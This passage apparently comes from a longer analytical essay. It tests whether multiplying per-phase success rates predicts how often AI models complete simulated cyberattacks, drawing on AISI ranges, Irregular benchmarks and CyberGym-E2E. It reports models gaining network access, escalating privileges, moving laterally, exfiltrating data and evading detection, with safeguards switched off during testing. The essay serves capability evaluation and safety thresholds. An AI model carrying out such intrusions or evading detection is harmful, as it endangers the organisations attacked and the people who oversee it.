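Anterola and colleagues ran into this problem in their July 2026 paper on common safety thresholds. They divide an attack on a large company's network into eight phases and give each one a conditional success rate:

| Phase | Success rate, given the earlier phases |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 1.00 |
| Initial access | 0.60 |
| Execution (running the attacker's code on a machine) | 0.50 |
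| Privilege escalation | 0.70 |
| Lateral movement between machines | 0.65 |
| Collection of data | 0.90 |
| Exfiltration (getting the data out) | 0.85 |
| Impact or monetization | 0.80 |

The product is 0.084, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. This success rate of 0.60 is about seven times the product. Anterola and colleagues regard the two figures as estimates of the same quantity, leave the difference as an open question, and use 0.60 to calculate harm.

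If they had used the product instead, their estimate of the extra harm from AI-assisted attacks on large companies would fall from $18 billion a year to about $2.5 billion. Their conclusion would still hold, because their benchmark for catastrophic harm is $1 billion and they attribute another $50 billion or so mostly to cheaper and more common crimes such as phishing.

The minimum of the eight phases is 0.50, the value for execution, which is much closer than the product to the test result of 0.60. This doesn't make the minimum the better rule, because the phases and the test cover different parts of an attack. AISI's ranges start with the attacker already having network access, so the test leaves out initial access. The Last Ones ends when the model has taken over the network, so it probably leaves out monetization too. Without those two phases, the minimum is still 0.50, but the product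 rises to 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 0.17. The test result is then about three and a half times the product, down from seven times.

Differences in the attacker and the defences could explain the rest. Anterola and colleagues took the phase values from SaferAI's ransomware model, which describes a human criminal group attacking a real company. That model has no separate step for evading defences because its other success rates already include the chance that the company's security stops the attack. The Last Ones has no defenders. For the values of the five remaining phases to multiply to 0.60, their geometric mean would have to be about 0.90 instead of 0.70, which seems a plausible difference between an undefended network and a defended one.

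The hard phases also differ. The ransomware study found that AI would help most with initial access and execution, whereas the bottlenecks on The Last Ones are lateral movement and exfiltration. Anterola and colleagues varied the values for those two phases over a wide range, and the product of all eight phases stayed between about 0.05 and 0.12. Even if both phases always succeeded, the product of the five phases inside the network would be 0.315.

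The 0.084 estimate is also the same for every AI model, because none of the phase values comes from testing one. In ten attempts each, Claude Opus 4.6 never completed The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 completed it twice, and an earlier version of Mythos Preview completed it three times. The exact 95% intervals for those results are 0 to 0.31, 0.03 to 0.56 and 0.07 to 0.65, all of which include 0.084. Only the interval for six completions, 0.26 to 0.88, excludes it. So the gap is partly a result of comparing a fixed estimate with the best model available at the time.

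Still, the paper contains another hint that its products over many phases are too low. Anterola and colleagues also assume a success rate for each type of attack without AI. The product of the phases matches this rate for phishing (both are 0.10) and nearly matches it for business email fraud (0.168 against 0.17). Those chains have only two or three phases with a value below 1. Ransomware against smaller companies has six, and its product is 0.037 against an assumed 0.20. For the enterprise attack, the product is 0.084 against an assumed 0.50, so the chain makes the attack look harder than they think it is without AI. They chose most of these numbers by judgement, so the pattern is weak evidence about real crime. But it suggests that people who find 0.50 reasonable for a whole attack set the phase values too low to multiply to 0.50.

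### The Last Ones

AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones. The network has no active defenders or defensive tooling, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI limits each run to 100 million tokens, and models were still making progress when they reached that limit.

For such a network, the tree in the running example omits entry and detection avoidance, so its root value is 0.72. Comparing the test result with the full tree's 0.216 would be the same kind of mistake as comparing 0.60 with 0.084.

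The result can change between checkpoints (saved versions) of the same model. The 3 completions in 10 that AISI reported in April and the 6 in 10 that Anterola and colleagues use come from different checkpoints of Mythos Preview, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With ten runs each, the improvement could be luck. However, the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one never did. This is some evidence that the improvement was real. AISI noted that the earlier checkpoint had got stuck on the ordinary IT sections of that range, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

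GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 now nearly complete the range's whole simulation, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. When strong models nearly always pass a test, we can't use it to check whether an estimate for them is too low.

Anterola and colleagues propose using The Last Ones as a threshold in its own right, which would avoid composition rules. A model would trigger stronger safeguards if its completion rate at 100 million tokens, over a fixed number of runs, was distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of the exact confidence interval was above zero. A single completion is enough to meet this condition, although they intended it to prevent one lucky run from deciding the result. One completion in ten runs, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.003. A company that wanted protection against luck would have to set a higher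 minimum for the lower end, such as 0.05.

### Steps completed and the chance of finishing

AISI also reported that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The fraction 22/32 ≈ 0.69 is not a per-step success rate. If it were, the chance of completing all 32 steps would be 0.69³², or roughly 1 in 160,000, but the model completed them all in 3 of 10 attempts.

The average measures how far the model gets, and the same average is compatible with very different completion rates. An average of 22 steps could come from a model that always stops after step 22 and never finishes, or from one that finishes 11 runs in 16 and fails at the first step in the other five, for a completion rate of 0.69. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged 22 steps, and Anterola and colleagues list them with 2 and 6 completions in 10. For Mythos Preview, their table pairs the average of 22 with the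 newer checkpoint's 6 completions, although AISI reported that average with the original 3 completions.

The calculation has to start from the completion rate. If all 32 steps have the same conditional success rate, a completion rate of 0.60 implies a per-step rate of 0.60^(1/32) ≈ 0.984, and a completion rate of 0.30 implies 0.963. A gain of about two percentage points per step therefore doubles the chance of finishing, so small improvements in reliability can look like sudden jumps on a long attack.

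Real steps aren't equally hard, and the average number of steps completed is weak evidence of this. If every step had a success rate of 0.963 and a run ended at its first failure, runs would average about 18 steps, and failed runs about 12. AISI's ten runs averaged about 22 steps. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps in total, so the other seven averaged nearly 18. This suggests that a few hard steps in the second half stopped most of the unfinished runs, though seven runs are too few to be sure.

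Checking the product rule requires leaf values from a source other than the runs they are meant to predict. An analyst could instead measure each step's conditional success rate on the range and multiply the rates. But if each run either completes a step or stops there, the product must equal the share of runs that finished, because each rate's numerator is the next rate's denominator. The rates are still useful for finding the bottleneck.

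### Irregular's skill scores and scenarios

Irregular tests the same models on separate skills and on whole operations, so its results provide a check on the attack-tree estimate. Its Atomic Challenges are short, single-objective tasks in three areas: simulated network attacks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and evading detection. Its CyScenarioBench consists of long scenarios in which a model has to plan, adapt and recover from failures.

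Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on both. Irregular's earlier report, *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, gives separate figures for Sol and adds skill scores for GPT-5.5. The table treats the three areas as required steps of one attack.

| Model | Network attack | Vulnerabilities | Evasion | Product | Minimum | Measured on scenarios |
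|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.54 | No average given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, earlier report | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra report | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

From Sol to Astra, the product rises from 0.41 to 0.52 and the minimum from 0.51 to 0.52, while the measured rate rises from 0.27 to 0.59. Both rules overestimate the rate for Sol and underestimate it for Astra, so they greatly underestimate the improvement.

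Whether the product does better than the minimum here depends on which scores we use for Sol. With the later report's scores, the product rises by 0.11 from Sol to Astra. With the earlier report's scores for Sol, it is 0.50 for Sol and 0.52 for Astra, so it hardly changes, like the minimum. Sol's product differs by 0.09 between the two reports, almost as much as the rise from Sol to Astra, although Sol's measured rate on the scenarios moved by only one point. Noise in three skill scores can therefore hide or create a difference between two generations of models.

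Astra's measured rate of 0.59 is also above the minimum of 0.52, which should be impossible if every scenario required evasion at the level of the skill test. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differ. Some scenarios may not require the model to avoid detection, or require an easier kind of evasion than the Atomic Challenges do.

Sol and Astra averaged 51% and 52% on evasion, but their successes were spread differently across the tasks. Sol solved all 22 medium and hard Atomic Challenges at least once, while Astra solved only 20. If Astra averaged 100% in the other two areas, both of its unsolved challenges must have been evasion tasks, so its success rate on the remaining evasion tasks was higher than 52%. If there were six evasion tasks, for example, Astra would have averaged 78% on the four it could solve. Sol sometimes succeeds at every evasion task, while Astra is reliable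 at some kinds of evasion and apparently unable to do others. Two models with nearly equal leaf values can therefore have quite different chances of success in a scenario that needs only one kind of evasion.

The other obvious possible cause of the mismatch is planning, which no Atomic Challenge tests by itself. Irregular found that Sol had clear limitations in orchestration and did worse when a task required it to stay coherent over a long period or make quick decisions. If we add planning to the tree as a fourth required step and choose its value to fit the measured rate, Sol's value is 0.27/0.41 ≈ 0.66, but Astra's is 0.59/0.52 ≈ 1.13, which is impossible for a probability. If we also remove evasion from the tree, the planning values become more plausible, at 0.34 for Sol and 0.59 for Astra, and planning then accounts for almost all of the improvement from Sol to Astra.

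That explanation fits what Irregular observed, but this is hardly a test of it, because an analyst can reproduce any measured rate below the product by adjusting one unknown value per model. Testing the explanation would require separately measuring how well models put known steps together, for instance by giving them the solution to each step of a scenario and seeing how often they still fail.

Saturation also contributed, because Sol already scored 85–94% on two of the three skills, so those scores could rise by at most 15 points. Scores on FrontierCyber, Irregular's test on real software and hardware with no planted flaws, had far more room to rise. Sol solved 34 of its 226 challenges (15%) and Astra solved 86 (38%). If these replace the vulnerability scores in the table, the minimum rises from 0.15 for Sol to 0.38 for Astra, and the product rises from 0.07 to 0.20. Both then increase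 by roughly the same factor as the measured rate, but they are much too low because breaking into up-to-date commercial systems is harder than what the scenarios require.

FrontierCyber also shows how hard it is to match a leaf test to a step of the same difficulty. Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty before the runs. Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium and 17% of the hard, while Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. An analyst who used these solve rates as leaf values would give both models a higher value for a "hard" step than for a "medium" one.

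### Zero Energy

The tests described so far used networks that the testers had deliberately made vulnerable, or skills that the analyst had chosen in advance. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, has no planted attack route. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the design of the range, which simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security architecture. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and automated protection software. A model starts connected to the network but without an account, and has to gain administrative control of the research section.

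GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI included as a control, failed every time. The exact 95% intervals for the success rate are 0.74 to 1 for 12 successes in 12 runs and 0.72 to 1 for 11 in 11.

Irregular's skill scores would not have predicted such a large difference between GPT-6 Astra and Sol. For Astra, the product and the minimum are both 0.52, and at that rate the probability of 11 successes in a row is less than one in a thousand. Leaving out evasion, which is reasonable because nobody was responding to alerts, raises Astra's estimate to 1. The same adjustment raises the product to 0.80 for Sol, which scored 6 and 15 points lower than Astra on the remaining skills. If 0.80 were Sol's real chance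 of success, even two failures in a row would have a probability of only 4%, and Sol failed every attempt.

An analyst can list the steps of a planted route and build a tree from them. On Zero Energy, there was no such list. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. An analyst could have drawn a tree with general leaves such as "higher privileges", but the value of each leaf would have depended on whether the model could find an approach that the testers hadn't thought of. Very few short skill tests measure that, though FrontierCyber probably comes closest.

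The runs were long but cheap. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. When the success rate is near 1, the cost per success is about the same as the cost per run. The newer model needs about a third of the time, but this difference doesn't show up in a skill score, or in the completion rate once both models always succeed.

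The result has limits that matter for any comparison with a tree. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, ran the network without a security team, and disabled one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, entirely on the company's own premises, and had none of the real users or forgotten old systems that attackers find elsewhere.

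A set-up mistake also made the attack easier. AISI intended the models to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services directly. In a tree, this removes a required step from the AND node. The test result therefore applies to a shorter attack than AISI designed, and an estimate that included the skipped step would be too low even if every leaf value were right. It's worth reading the logs of a full attack test before using its result to correct an estimate, because a model may have reached the goal by a path that the tree or the tester didn't include.

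### Isolated and chained stages on the same tasks

The cleanest comparison of separate and combined steps comes from *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark mostly about defence that contains 920 real vulnerabilities from 139 open-source projects. In the patch-only setting, a model receives an input that crashes the program and a record of the crash, and has to repair the flaw. In the end-to-end setting, it gets only the program's code and has to find a flaw, produce an input that triggers it, and repair it without breaking the program's other functions.

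Patching isn't a step in an attack, but the comparison still tests the composition rules because both settings use the same projects. The patch-only rate serves as the separately measured skill. The rate for finding a flaw comes from the first stage of the chain, since nothing comes before it. The table shows percentages, and each task had a limit of $10 and 90 minutes unless stated otherwise.

| Model | Finds a flaw | Repairs a supplied flaw | Product | Minimum | Does both in one run |
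|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 30.2 | 58.5 | 17.7 | 30.2 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.6 | 77.6 | 23.0 | 29.6 | 22.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.9 | 82.3 | 20.5 | 24.9 | 19.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.7 | 84.1 | 33.4 | 39.7 | 37.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4 | 83.0 | 39.3 | 47.4 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9 | 87.1 | 59.1 | 67.9 | 65.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 66.3 | 85.8 | 56.9 | 66.3 | 62.6 |

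Shi and colleagues tested the first three models on an initial set of 615 tasks and the others on all 920. For the newer models, the measured rate always lies between the product and the minimum, as it should when dependence is positive, and is closer to the minimum. GPT-5.4 repairs 87% of the flaws it is given but 97% of the ones it has found itself (65.9 out of 67.9). A model that has worked out how to trigger a flaw presumably understands it already, and it also tends to find the flaws that are easier for it.

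Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse than the product. Opus 4.5 repaired 82% of the flaws it was given but only 77% of those it found itself. Over half of its runs hit the cost limit, so it often had little budget left for the repair. Because the two steps share a budget, the dependence between them runs in the opposite direction here and lowers the chance of completing both.

The budget's effect is even clearer for Opus 4.6. Removing the cost limit raised its patch-only rate from 84.1% to 85.8% and its end-to-end rate from 37.9% to 62.6%. An evaluator who looked only at the patching test would conclude that the limit hardly mattered.

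Retrying failed tasks helped less than it would have if the attempts were independent. Without a cost limit, Opus 4.5 completed 34.1% of the tasks. Shi and colleagues then gave it a fresh attempt at the tasks it had failed, along with a summary of what had gone wrong, and the total rose to 41.2%. Two independent attempts would have given 1 − 0.659² ≈ 57%. They also found that without the summary, a model that fails a task once overwhelmingly fails it again.

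The benchmark also contains a hidden OR node, because any genuine flaw in the project counts in the end-to-end setting, and the model often repairs a different flaw from the one on record. GPT-5.4 completed 65.9% of tasks by that standard, but its repair also fixed the recorded flaw in only 22.2% of tasks. A skill test built around one known flaw can therefore make an attacker who would accept any flaw look about a third as capable.

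These figures cover only two steps and one type of programming error in C and C++ code, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. For the newer models tested, the product and the minimum were each within about seven percentage points of the measured rate. Over 32 steps, an error of that relative size at every step would compound into a very large one.

### An early test of the product rule

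Researchers had already found in 2024 that multiplying the success rates of a task's stages gave too low an estimate. AI agents rarely finished long tasks then, and evaluators needed a way to estimate very small success rates. A Google DeepMind team led by Mary Phuong proposed the milestone method, in which evaluators divide a task into stages, measure how often the agent completes each one, and multiply the rates. If the agent fails a stage, evaluators move it to the position it would have reached by succeeding, so that every stage gets enough attempts.

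That year, in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Axel Højmark, Govind Pimpale and colleagues compared the method's estimates with how often agents actually solved the tasks. The milestone estimates varied less between sets of runs than a simple count of successes, but they were biased, and too low for many realistic tasks. Højmark and colleagues traced the bias to the method's restrictive assumptions about how an agent solves a task.

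A fixed list of stages can have that effect because it leaves out other routes to the goal. Suppose an agent passes each of two milestones half the time, so the product is 0.25. If it reaches the goal in another 10% of attempts by a route that skips the first milestone, its true success rate is 0.35. The method also gives an agent no credit for going back from the second stage to correct a mistake in the first.

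Since then, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues have calculated an upper limit on the success rate instead of a single estimate. Models have also become good enough to finish the tests. Until Mythos Preview in April 2026, no model had completed The Last Ones, so an estimate built from its steps was the only way to get a success rate above zero. For Mythos Preview, AISI could calculate the rate by counting completed attempts.

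The original problem arises again on Zero Energy, where Sol's measured success rate is zero and a developer might want to know whether the real rate is 1% or 20%. The milestone method would need a list of stages to start Sol from, but AISI did not plant a route that could supply one. The successful Astra runs might provide a list, but the resulting estimate would only be the chance that Sol succeeds by following Astra's path.
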